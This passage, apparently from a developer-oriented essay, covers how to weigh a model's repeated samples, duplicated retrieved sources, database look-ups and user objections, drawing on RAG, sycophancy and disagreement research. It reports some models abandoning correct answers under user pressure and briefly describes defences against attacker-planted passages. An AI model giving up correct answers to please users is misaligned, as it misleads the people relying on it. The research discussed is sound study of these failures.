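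Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but it overcorrected. It accepted none of the claims, even though three reprints are as much evidence as one report, and with one report it accepted 64 percent. It did better when it could also answer "unsure", choosing that for every claim with the note and for 89 percent of claims with a single report. Rewording made the copies harder to discount. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36 percent of the claims in the true-or-false version.

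Copies seem to matter less when a model only has to find an answer in the documents. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave small open models up to five documents per question. The questions were about fictional events, and models could answer them only 1 to 3 percent of the time without documents. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of one document didn't significantly improve the answers, while adding documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17 to 47 percent.

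That gain probably came from a second description helping the models find or understand a fact they had missed in the first. It wasn't corroboration in the usual sense, because there were no false sources for the others to correct. Ross and colleagues had checked that every document supported the right answer. Variety among documents can therefore improve a model's reading even when it gives no evidence about whether the sources are independent.

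### When the model answers from memory

A model can also give its remembered answer even when a document in the prompt contradicts it. The answer then seems to come from the document but is another sample of the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict between memory and document from conflicts between retrieved documents and from conflicts within the model's memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer.

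*FIDES* (2026) measures the conflict between a model's memory and documents by editing the answer in a passage, for instance so that it gives Anthony Eden when the model's own answer is Winston Churchill. It excludes questions that the model can't answer without a passage, because those involve no real conflict. With ordinary retrieval, Llama-2-13B scored 61 to 69 out of 100 for faithfulness to the passage on three sets of questions. AdaCAD, a method that gives more weight to words the passage makes more likely, raised the scores to between 77 and 81. Llama-2-13B dates from 2023, so current models may score differently.

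In these tests, a model answers wrongly if it follows a false page over its correct memory. Gemini 3 made the opposite mistake when it trusted its outdated memory of the year over correct evidence. A model needs to reject false pages and accept true updates, but it can have trouble telling them apart.

Metales and colleagues tested falsehoods that contradicted facts the models had learned, and legitimate updates to such facts. Without any reports, the models accepted 5 to 7 percent of either kind. With three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 41 percent of the updates and 31 percent of the falsehoods, and phi4 accepted 28 and 25 percent. The models still did not accept most claims, and the reports changed their verdicts nearly as often for falsehoods as for true updates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a true update as a falsehood, so its acceptance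 had a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

Retrieval may be least effective at correcting the errors that sampling misses. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes a model's resistance to a document to the certainty of its memory, which depends on how often and how consistently the fact appeared in the training data. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample is likely to be highly certain of it. If so, the model will override the document most often on the questions where sampling fails to reveal the error.

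Even a model that gives the right answer may not treat the documents as real. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro about current events in February 2026, with search switched on and the date in the prompt. In its displayed reasoning, the model called real news satire, a simulation or a test, though its final answers were nearly always reasonable. This is one user's account, but it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a model will accept the pages it is given.

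A developer can check where an answer comes from by editing the page. If the page says G12C and the model answers G12C, the developer can change the page to G12D and ask again. If the model still answers G12C, it is probably relying on memory, in which case its first answer provided no evidence from the page.

### Keeping the sources separate

To get independent evidence from documents, the software has to keep them apart until each has produced an answer.

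1. Search without naming the disputed answer. A search for "sotorasib G12D" favours pages that mention G12D.
2. Group the pages by origin, so that copies of one report stay together.
3. Show the model one group at a time, each in a fresh conversation. Tell it to answer only from those pages, and to say so if they don't contain the answer. Two or three samples per group will expose most random misreadings.
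4. Count one vote for each group, however many pages or samples it has, and compare the votes.

For the second step, *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a workable rule. Sources count as independent only if they have at least two different "evidence roots". A page's evidence root is where its support for the claim first came from. Reposts share a root, as do pages based on one press release, several channels of one organization, and repeated queries to one dataset.

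The third step resembles RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 against pages planted by an attacker. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the software then combines the answers, so an attacker who controls a few passages can change only a few answers. This works only if the bad passages are a minority. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together. RobustRAG doesn't group passages by origin, so a false report that many outlets have copied could make up most of the search results and determine the combined answer, even without an attacker.

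Metales and colleagues tested keeping only one report from each detected group of copies. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. Before filtering, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. Afterwards it accepted 9 percent when the false reports were plain copies, 14 percent when a language model had reworded them, and 34 percent when the rewording also added invented details. Filtering led phi4 to accept only 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, but Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer.

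To detect reworded copies, Metales and colleagues measured how many of the names in a later report were absent from an earlier one, because reporters who gather their own information usually mention some different people and places. This measure separated language models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99), but it recognized only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from the same source as another article. Pages that seem independent after such a check may still have one origin. Outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other's text are even harder to detect, and the researchers leave that problem open.

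Grouping the pages also doesn't remove the dependence that comes from having the same model read them all. If the model misreads a unit or an abbreviation, it may do so on every page, and the five votes will agree because of that error. Using a different company's model for some of the groups would help to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistake.

### Three databases and a missing reference

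When several public databases are used to check whether a scientific reference exists, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining them, as Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show in *HALLMARK*. They looked up 1,119 references in CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv. Of these, 513 were valid, and the rest were invented or had false details, such as the wrong authors. A database counted as containing a reference if it returned a closely matching title.

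The methods in the first three rows below use the same look-ups and differ only in the rule for flagging a reference. The fourth row is for a separate tool that also compares details such as authors and venue with the record it finds. The last column gives a flag's likelihood ratio in favor of the reference being false.

| Flag a reference if | False references flagged | Valid references flagged | Likelihood ratio (arithmetic) |
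|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| Most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |
| It is absent or its details conflict | 82.0% | 5.1% | 16 |

No database is complete, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of the three. Flagging a reference only when all three lack it cuts false alarms from 73 to 5 percent. But this rule misses three-quarters of the false references, largely because many attach wrong details to a real title, which the databases find. A tool that compares the details catches most of these, but Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper bound.

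When most references are genuine, even a 5 percent false-alarm rate wrongly flags many of them. If 2 percent of the references in submitted papers are false, only about one in ten flags would be correct under the all-three rule, and about one in forty under the any-database rule.

Models with look-up tools tended to follow the worst of these rules, flagging a reference as soon as one search found nothing. In tests from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13 percent of valid references when it relied on memory and 43 percent when it could call a reference-checking tool, though it also caught more of the false ones with the tool.

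A search can also find nothing because the request failed. A fourth database, Semantic Scholar, returned an error on every request during the comparison of rules, so the researchers left it out. Software that records such an error as "not found" would treat a real paper as invented.

### When one look-up is enough

A single look-up can outweigh any number of samples when the source records the fact directly, is up to date, and returns the right record. Installers fetch packages from the registry, so its list settles whether a package named by the model exists. A correctly set clock settles what year it is. Finding no record counts as much as finding one only if the source is also complete and the search worked. CrossRef is incomplete, so a reference missing from it may still exist.

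In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the odds were 11 to 1 that an answer was right when ten samples agreed on it. On a two-option question like those, a look-up that contradicts the answer outweighs the samples if it is right more than 92 percent of the time. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, the odds are nearly 90 to 1 against the samples' answer. This assumes that the look-up's errors are independent of the model's.

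Drawing more samples wouldn't correct the answer, because a firmly learned mistake recurs in those too. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu found that the spread of Llama-3.1-8B's samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.71, and that increasing the number of samples to 24 didn't improve it. Hu recommends giving a model new information, such as retrieved evidence, before it revises an answer, instead of filtering out bad revisions afterwards.

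Many questions have no such source. The label settles which mutation regulators approved sotorasib for, but not why the drug stops working in some patients. For questions like that, a developer has to compare sources with separate origins.

Where a decisive source exists, the software should apply the result itself if it can, rather than leave that to the model. Bing's chatbot printed the correct date and then said that February 2023 came before December 2022. Giving it the date again might not have helped, but one line of code would have compared the two dates correctly.

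## What a user's objection is worth against self-agreement

Many disputes between a user and a model cannot be settled with a single look-up. The developer then has to weigh ten matching samples against one person who disagrees. Psychologists have studied a similar comparison in humans by measuring how much a person's second guess adds compared with a guess from someone else.

### Asking one person twice

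In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people for numbers they were unlikely to know, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* cites several later studies that also found that averaging one person's guesses helps, but less than averaging guesses from different people.

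*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses data from contests that a Dutch casino chain held at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors estimated how many small objects were in a container, and the closest estimates shared a €100,000 prize each year. Players submitted nearly 1.2 million estimates, and many entered more than once. The researchers calculated that averaging an unlimited number of estimates from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one estimate each from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from players improving as they went along. Without that improvement, the range was about 1.5 to 1.6 people.

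Their explanation divides each error into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance τ², and noise that changes from one guess to the next, with variance σ². Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging guesses from T people divides both the noise and the personal bias by T in variance. The two methods are equally accurate when

T = (τ² + σ²)/τ² = 1 + σ²/τ².

The variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so T is about 1.5. Kish's formula gives the same limit, 1/ρ. Apart from the shared bias, two guesses by one person have a correlation ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about two-thirds, so 1/ρ is also about 1.5.

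Asking more people doesn't remove a bias they share. In 2015, people estimated how many casino chips were in a container. It held 22,186, and the geometric mean of all the estimates was 86 percent too high. Asking several models has a similar problem when they have learned the same misconception.

The correlation between a player's first two estimates was more than 0.8 when the player entered them together, but about 0.5 when the player entered them several weeks apart. Players chose when to enter, so the delay may not explain all of the difference, and an earlier replication had found no benefit from delay. Waiting helps even less with a language model. People forget their first guess and notice new things, but a model's weights stay the same until its developer changes them, so ten samples drawn over three weeks are no more varied than ten drawn in a minute.

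Averaging numerical guesses can also cancel part of the error, when some guesses are too high and others too low. If ten samples all give G12D, combining them doesn't reduce the error.

### The diner who rechecks the sum

Philosophers have asked how much people should change their minds when someone equally well informed disagrees. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen describes two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen says that the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and think the two answers about equally likely.

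Christensen bases this on a principle he calls Independence, under which people shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own view when they judge how much weight to give a dissenter's opinion. Otherwise the first friend could argue that anyone who got $45 must be wrong because the answer is $43, and could dismiss any number of experts in the same way. Christensen adds that learning that a reliable friend also got $43 should make a person more confident, but reflecting on having gotten $43 oneself adds nothing.

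Critics of Independence describe a more careful diner. He works out the sum on paper, checks it, and redoes it several ways on a calculator, getting $43 every time. His friend says that the answer is $45 and that she checked too. Many people feel he can stay almost as confident as before, so it seems he may rely on his own calculations after all.

Christensen agrees that the diner can hold firm, but for a reason that doesn't depend on the $43 figure. Two people who checked so carefully would rarely get different answers, so something unusual must have happened. One of them may be joking, drunk, or not really checking. The diner can rule out most of these possibilities for himself but not for his friend. Christensen calls this kind of self-knowledge "personal information", a term he takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. The diner could have made this argument before he saw the bill,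 so it doesn't assume that his answer is right.

A developer can defend self-agreement in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with known answers, the model was right on 92 percent of those where all ten samples agreed. That figure doesn't depend on whether sotorasib targets G12C, and the developer could have measured it before anyone asked about the drug. So citing it against an objection doesn't assume the model is right about the drug.

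Without such a test, the value of citing the ten samples depends on which kind of error the user suspects. If the user suspects a random slip, matching samples are a good reply. In the example, unanimity rules out 140 of the model's 200 wrong answers, but none of the other 60. If the user suspects that the model has learned something false, all the samples come from the disputed belief, so citing them as proof begs the question.

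The careful diner doesn't have this problem, because Christensen says that the total on the bill is easy to read. If the diner had misread a smudged total, he would have got the same wrong answer on paper and on the calculator, however often he repeated the sum. A friend who had read the total correctly would have disagreed with him, and he would have been mistaken to conclude that something was wrong with her.

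Another of Christensen's examples fits a firmly learned mistake even better. A volunteer in a drug trial takes a pill that is equally likely to be a placebo or a drug that impairs his algebra. The drug doesn't make people feel impaired, and tapes of earlier trials show him heatedly defending obvious errors. His confidence is no evidence that he took the placebo, because he would feel just as sure on the drug.

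### Supporters who only repeat a view

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject should choose between two experts who disagree. He objects to counting how many other experts support each side, using the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own belief, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

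He proves this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the disputed claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The ratio for both believing it is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor is the value of one expert's opinion, and the second is what the other expert's agreement adds. A blind follower always agrees, so the second factor is 1/1. It is also 1 for someone who agrees with the first expert 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, if that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is less likely to agree when the first one is wrong.

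Agreement can still count as evidence when people learned of a claim from the same source. Goldman gives the example of someone who listens to an expert's reasons, looks for problems the expert hadn't considered, and finds that the reasons survive. That person might have rejected a false claim, so the agreement counts. In "Disagreement and Belief Dependence", her chapter in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Lackey defends the view that the number of people who agree matters. She argues that it is hard to specify what kind of dependence would make a further opinion worthless, since people can rely on one source and still judge it for themselves.

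*Belief dependence* (2019) proposes judging a shared belief by how predictable the agreement was. If anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's. After ten matching samples from a model, an eleventh is easy to predict, so it adds little evidence. A user's opinion is usually harder to predict from the model's answer, so it may add some.

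### How an objection changes the odds

An objection's likelihood ratio is how many times more often users make it when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose users name the other option in reply to 10 percent of the model's wrong answers and 2 percent of its right ones, which gives a ratio of 5. In the example of 1,000 two-option questions, ten matching samples gave odds of 680 to 60, or about 11 to 1, that the answer was right. Users would name the other option in reply to about 14 of those 680 right answers and 6 of the 60 wrong ones. So a unanimous answer that draws this objection still has a 69 percent chance of being right.

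The table shows the chance that the model's answer is right after each of three kinds of objection. The objections' likelihood ratios are assumed values that represent weak, moderate and strong evidence.

| Objection | Likelihood ratio | All ten samples agree | Samples not yet drawn | Samples split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any objection | – | 92% | 80% | 46% |
| "Are you sure?" | 1.2 | 90% | 77% | 42% |
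| The user names the other answer | 5 | 69% | 44% | 15% |
| An expert gives a reason that can be checked | 30 | 27% | 12% | 3% |

If the developer wants to keep whichever answer is more likely, ten matching samples change the decision only when the objection's ratio is between 4 and about 11, as it is when the user names the other answer. The odds before sampling were 4 to 1, so if the ratio is below 4, the model should keep its answer even without more samples. If the ratio is above about 11, it should yield even if all ten samples agree.

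These calculations assume that users are as likely to notice the model's unanimous mistakes as its other ones, which may not be true when the mistake is a popular one. Users who share the mistaken belief won't object when the model repeats it, but will object to the right answer. For example, someone who remembers a seahorse emoji would dispute the correct answer that there has never been one. On such questions an objection can have a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would raise the chance that a unanimous answer is right from 92 to 96 percent.

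When a question has more than two possible answers, the model and the user can both be wrong. If an objection lowers the probability that the model's answer is right to 27 percent, the remaining 73 percent is split between the user's answer and all the others. The model might then have good reason to withdraw its own answer without adopting the user's.

Checking an independent source can reverse these results. Suppose the source is right 95 percent of the time on these two-option questions, and its errors are unrelated to those of the model and the user. The odds that the model is right are then multiplied by 19 if the source supports the model and divided by 19 if it supports the user. After a user names the other answer, the chance that the model is right rises from 69 to 98 percent if the source supports the model, and falls to 11 percent if it supports the user. After the expert gives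 a reason, the corresponding chances are 88 percent and 2 percent.

A checkable reason also gives the model a source to check. If a user writes that the drug's label lists G12D, anyone can test that claim by reading the label. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a layperson can judge whether it is true, and esoteric if only an expert can. A model may be unable to judge whether a user is an expert, but it can still look up a claim about what a document contains. If it finds the same page the user read, though, its agreement with the user isn't a second piece of evidence, because the page itself may be wrong.

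### Users who repeat themselves

Goldman's formula applies to users as well as to experts. Suppose a user names the other answer, then repeats it twice without giving a reason. If the developer's software treated each repeat as new evidence with a ratio of 5, the chance that a unanimous answer was right would fall from 69 percent to 31 and then to 8. This is the same mistake as treating ten samples from one model as ten independent witnesses. If four-fifths of users who are right repeat their objection, and four-fifths of users who are wrong do too, the repetition has a ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 69 percent.

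A repeated objection can still be evidence if something has happened since the first one. Suppose the model explains its answer, and 60 percent of the users who are right still object after reading it, compared with 40 percent of those who are wrong. The second objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and lowers the chance that the model is right to 60 percent. Like Goldman's critical listener, these users could have changed their minds, and the ones who were wrong did so more often.

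Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested models with eight kinds of follow-up message, including a polite "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a claim that the user is an expert. In one experiment, they sent the same message round after round. A user can type any of these messages without knowing anything about the subject, so the claim to be an expert is closer to bare doubt than to the expert's checkable reason in the table.

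Li and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every objection was mistaken and a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that a good model should also correct its errors, but their test can't measure whether it does.

Some users object because another chatbot gave them a different answer. In the earlier example of two models that are each right on 80 percent of questions, the second disagrees with 10 percent of the first one's right answers and 64 percent of its wrong ones. If a user passes on every such disagreement, an objection is 6.4 times as likely when the first model is wrong as when it is right. Such an objection deserves serious attention, but three users who all consulted the same chatbot are passing on only one chatbot's answer. The developer's software should not settle the matter by asking that chatbot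 again, either.

Users who check an answer with another chatbot and don't object provide weaker evidence than users who do. If both chatbots make the same mistake, the user sees two matching answers and has no reason to object. If both run on the same model, the user has only drawn another sample from it. When that sample disagrees, the developer learns that the model is less consistent than its first ten samples suggested.

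### How ten models responded to suggestions

A policy for handling user objections has to be tested with both right and wrong suggestions. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) used a benchmark of four-option questions called SycoBench-600. The user suggested a particular wrong option when the model's first answer was right, and the right option when the first answer was wrong. The main score is selectivity, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected minus the share of right answers that it gave up.

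The results come from a reanalysis of published logs from seven models and new runs of three small ones. The last column below shows what share of suggestions would have to be right for the model's changes to do more good than harm. This assumes that every suggestion either corrects a wrong answer or disputes a right one, as in the benchmark.

| Model | First answer right | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) | Suggestions that must be right (arithmetic) |
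|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 45.6 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7% | 9.9% | 43.4% | 33.5 | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 | 11% |
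| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 13.4 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 | 58% |

SmolLM3 adopted every suggestion, right or wrong. Gemma did worse, because it was more likely to abandon a right answer than to accept a correction. These are older or very small models, so while the figures show how much behaviour can vary, they don't show how current frontier models behave.

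Selectivity gives equal weight to right and wrong suggestions, which makes sense if users are right half the time. If only 10 of every 100 suggestions were right, GPT-4o would correct about 8 answers and spoil 7 or 8, barely improving on never changing an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a net gain of nearly two answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku would correct all 10 wrong answers but abandon 43 of the 90 right ones. Choosing among these models therefore requires an estimate of how often users are right.

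The benchmark also tests vaguer objections to right answers, in which the user either expresses doubt or says that an expert, an authority or a textbook disagrees. The table shows that GPT-4o-mini gave up only 3.9 percent of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong option. But only 29.8 percent of its first answers were right and survived all three kinds of pressure, so it gave up about 62 percent of its right answers under at least one. It must therefore have given up at least 58 percent in response to doubt or a claim of authority. A specific suggestion is normally better evidence than bare doubt, so a model that responds sensibly would show the opposite pattern. The model may be able to recognize that a named option is wrong, while a vague objection leaves it to look for an alternative.

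Among the local models, an appeal to authority made Gemma give up 36.5 percentage points more of its right answers than simple doubt did, but the two objections had almost the same effect on Qwen3. Gemma's response to a correct suggestion also depended on the wording. Three versions of the same correction all led to the same decision to change or keep the answer on only 7.8 percent of the questions. When Nee and colleagues asked Gemma the original question three times, its answers matched on 99.2 percent of the questions. They ran it at a temperature of zero, so this agreement did not indicate how the model would respond to an objection.

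Nee and colleagues also had the seven published models vote, using their first answers. The most common answer was right on 88.6 percent of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was right on 95.3 percent. The average error correlation was 0.285, so the seven votes were equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. Part of the shortfall came from counting ties as wrong. The vote produced a clear winner on 97.3 percent of the questions and was right on 91.1 percent of those, still below Gemini's score.

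At least one of the seven models was right on 99.8 percent of the questions. As with the questions on Colombian law, some of that may be luck, since seven random guesses would include a right answer 87 percent of the time. A rule that weighted each model's vote by its record on other questions reached 96.2 percent accuracy. With weights based on the overall accuracy in the table, one vote from Gemini would count as much as five or six from Mistral. So a simple vote by weaker models is a poor way to decide who is right when a user disputes an answer from the best model on a panel.

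### Do models defend their more confident answers?

Even when self-agreement is a good guide to which answers are right, a model may not use it when someone objects. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured how confident models were in their answers, then told them the answers were wrong. They scored how consistently a model's rate of keeping its answers rose with its confidence, from +1 if it always rose to −1 if it always fell.

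Pal and colleagues measured the confidence of three open models by repeated sampling, the measure closest to self-agreement, and scored how consistently that confidence was related to whether the model held firm. Average scores across four sets of questions were 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.57 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.68 for Mistral Small, but scores on individual sets varied widely. They ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 on questions about what a piece of code would do, while Llama scored 0.02 on GPQA, which is almost no consistent relation.

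Confidence for GPT-4o and the other closed models came from the probabilities the models gave their answers instead of from repeated samples. GPT-4o's score averaged 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 0.44 and was −0.17 on GPQA. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, Llama scored 0.64 with sampled confidence but −0.89 with answer probabilities. The way a researcher measures confidence can therefore reverse the finding on whether a model defends its confident answers.

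The score depends only on order, so a model that abandons 90 percent of its confident answers and 95 percent of its uncertain ones could still score +1. A high score is also useful only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks correctness. If a high-scoring model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, it would stick to that answer more than almost any other. However, Pal and colleagues found that all the models held firm more often when they were right, though by very different amounts.

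Instructions can help a little. Telling models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the others raised Llama's average score with sampled confidence from 0.59 to 0.75. A developer could also give the model its actual level of self-agreement, or have the software apply the rule directly, but would first need to know how often answers with high agreement are right.

### How often users are right

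None of these studies measures how often real users are right when they object. Li and colleagues made every objection wrong, and Nee and colleagues chose which suggestions would be right. The likelihood ratios in the worked example depend on who the users are and what they choose to dispute, so neither study can supply them.

CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports on a poll by the technology company TELUS Digital of 1,000 US adults who regularly use AI. Sixty percent had challenged an AI assistant with a question such as "Are you sure?", and 14 percent said the assistant had changed its answer. Of those who saw a change, 25 percent thought the new answer was more accurate, 8 percent thought it was worse, 40 percent found it about the same, and 26 percent couldn't tell.

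Three times as many people in the poll saw the answer improve after a challenge as saw it get worse, so the poll doesn't support CXM's comparison of challenging an AI to flipping a coin. It also doesn't show that users were usually right, because it included no check of the answers, and people who have just objected may be inclined to think well of an answer that moves toward their view. The poll also leaves out cases where the assistant kept its answer, which could include many correct objections.

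A developer could use conversation logs to compare how often users object to right and wrong answers. Reviewers would first check a random sample of the model's answers against reliable sources, without seeing the users' replies. They would need separate figures for objections that only express doubt, those that name another answer, and those that give a checkable reason. They would also need separate figures for each subject, since a nurse disputing a drug dose and a passer-by disputing a date could be right at very different rates. Checking only disputed answers would show how often the users who objected were right, but not how much more common objections are when the answer is wrong.

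### Holding firm without matching samples

A model can have good reason to keep its answer even if nobody has sampled it again. Goldman suggests that past record may be the best evidence a layperson has for choosing between experts. A layperson can often check an expert's old claims even when they can't check the current ones. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Developers can grade a model in the same way, on questions whose answers have since become known.

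This kind of evidence satisfies Christensen's principle, because a track record on other questions doesn't rely on the reasoning behind the disputed answer. His first two diners should treat their answers as about equally likely only because their records are equally good. If one were right 98 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, and their errors were independent, then when exactly one of them was right, the odds would be about 5 to 1 that it was the more accurate diner.

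Suppose a model has been right on 99 percent of questions like the one in dispute. If a user names the other answer, with a ratio of 5 as before, the model's answer still has a 95 percent chance of being right. After the same objection, the 80 percent model's answer had only a 69 percent chance of being right, even with ten matching samples. A good record can therefore justify more resistance than self-agreement can, as long as it comes from similar questions. Accuracy on general trivia, for example, is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about cancer drugs.

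The evidence for an answer counts too. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to some conciliatory views because they let people's opinions swamp the evidence behind them. Christensen replies that a principle about disagreement describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and leaves the rest in place. So a derivation the user can follow, or a passage the user can open, still supports a model's answer after someone objects to it. Showing this evidence also gives a user who is wrong a reason to change their mind.

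Low self-agreement doesn't justify giving in to pressure either. In the example of 1,000 questions, a split divided the odds that an answer was right by 4.7. If a split reduced the odds by the same factor for the 99 percent model, its answer would still have a 95 percent chance of being right before the user objected, and an 81 percent chance after the user named the other answer.

For the 80 percent model, a split leaves the answer with only a 46 percent chance of being right. That is a reason to check the answer or tell the user it is uncertain, even before the user says anything. If the user then makes a complaint that people make equally often about right and wrong answers, the chance is still 46 percent. On an open question, the user's alternative may be even less likely to be right. Ten samples that split six ways suggest the model may not know the answer, but they don't show that the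 user's answer is correct.
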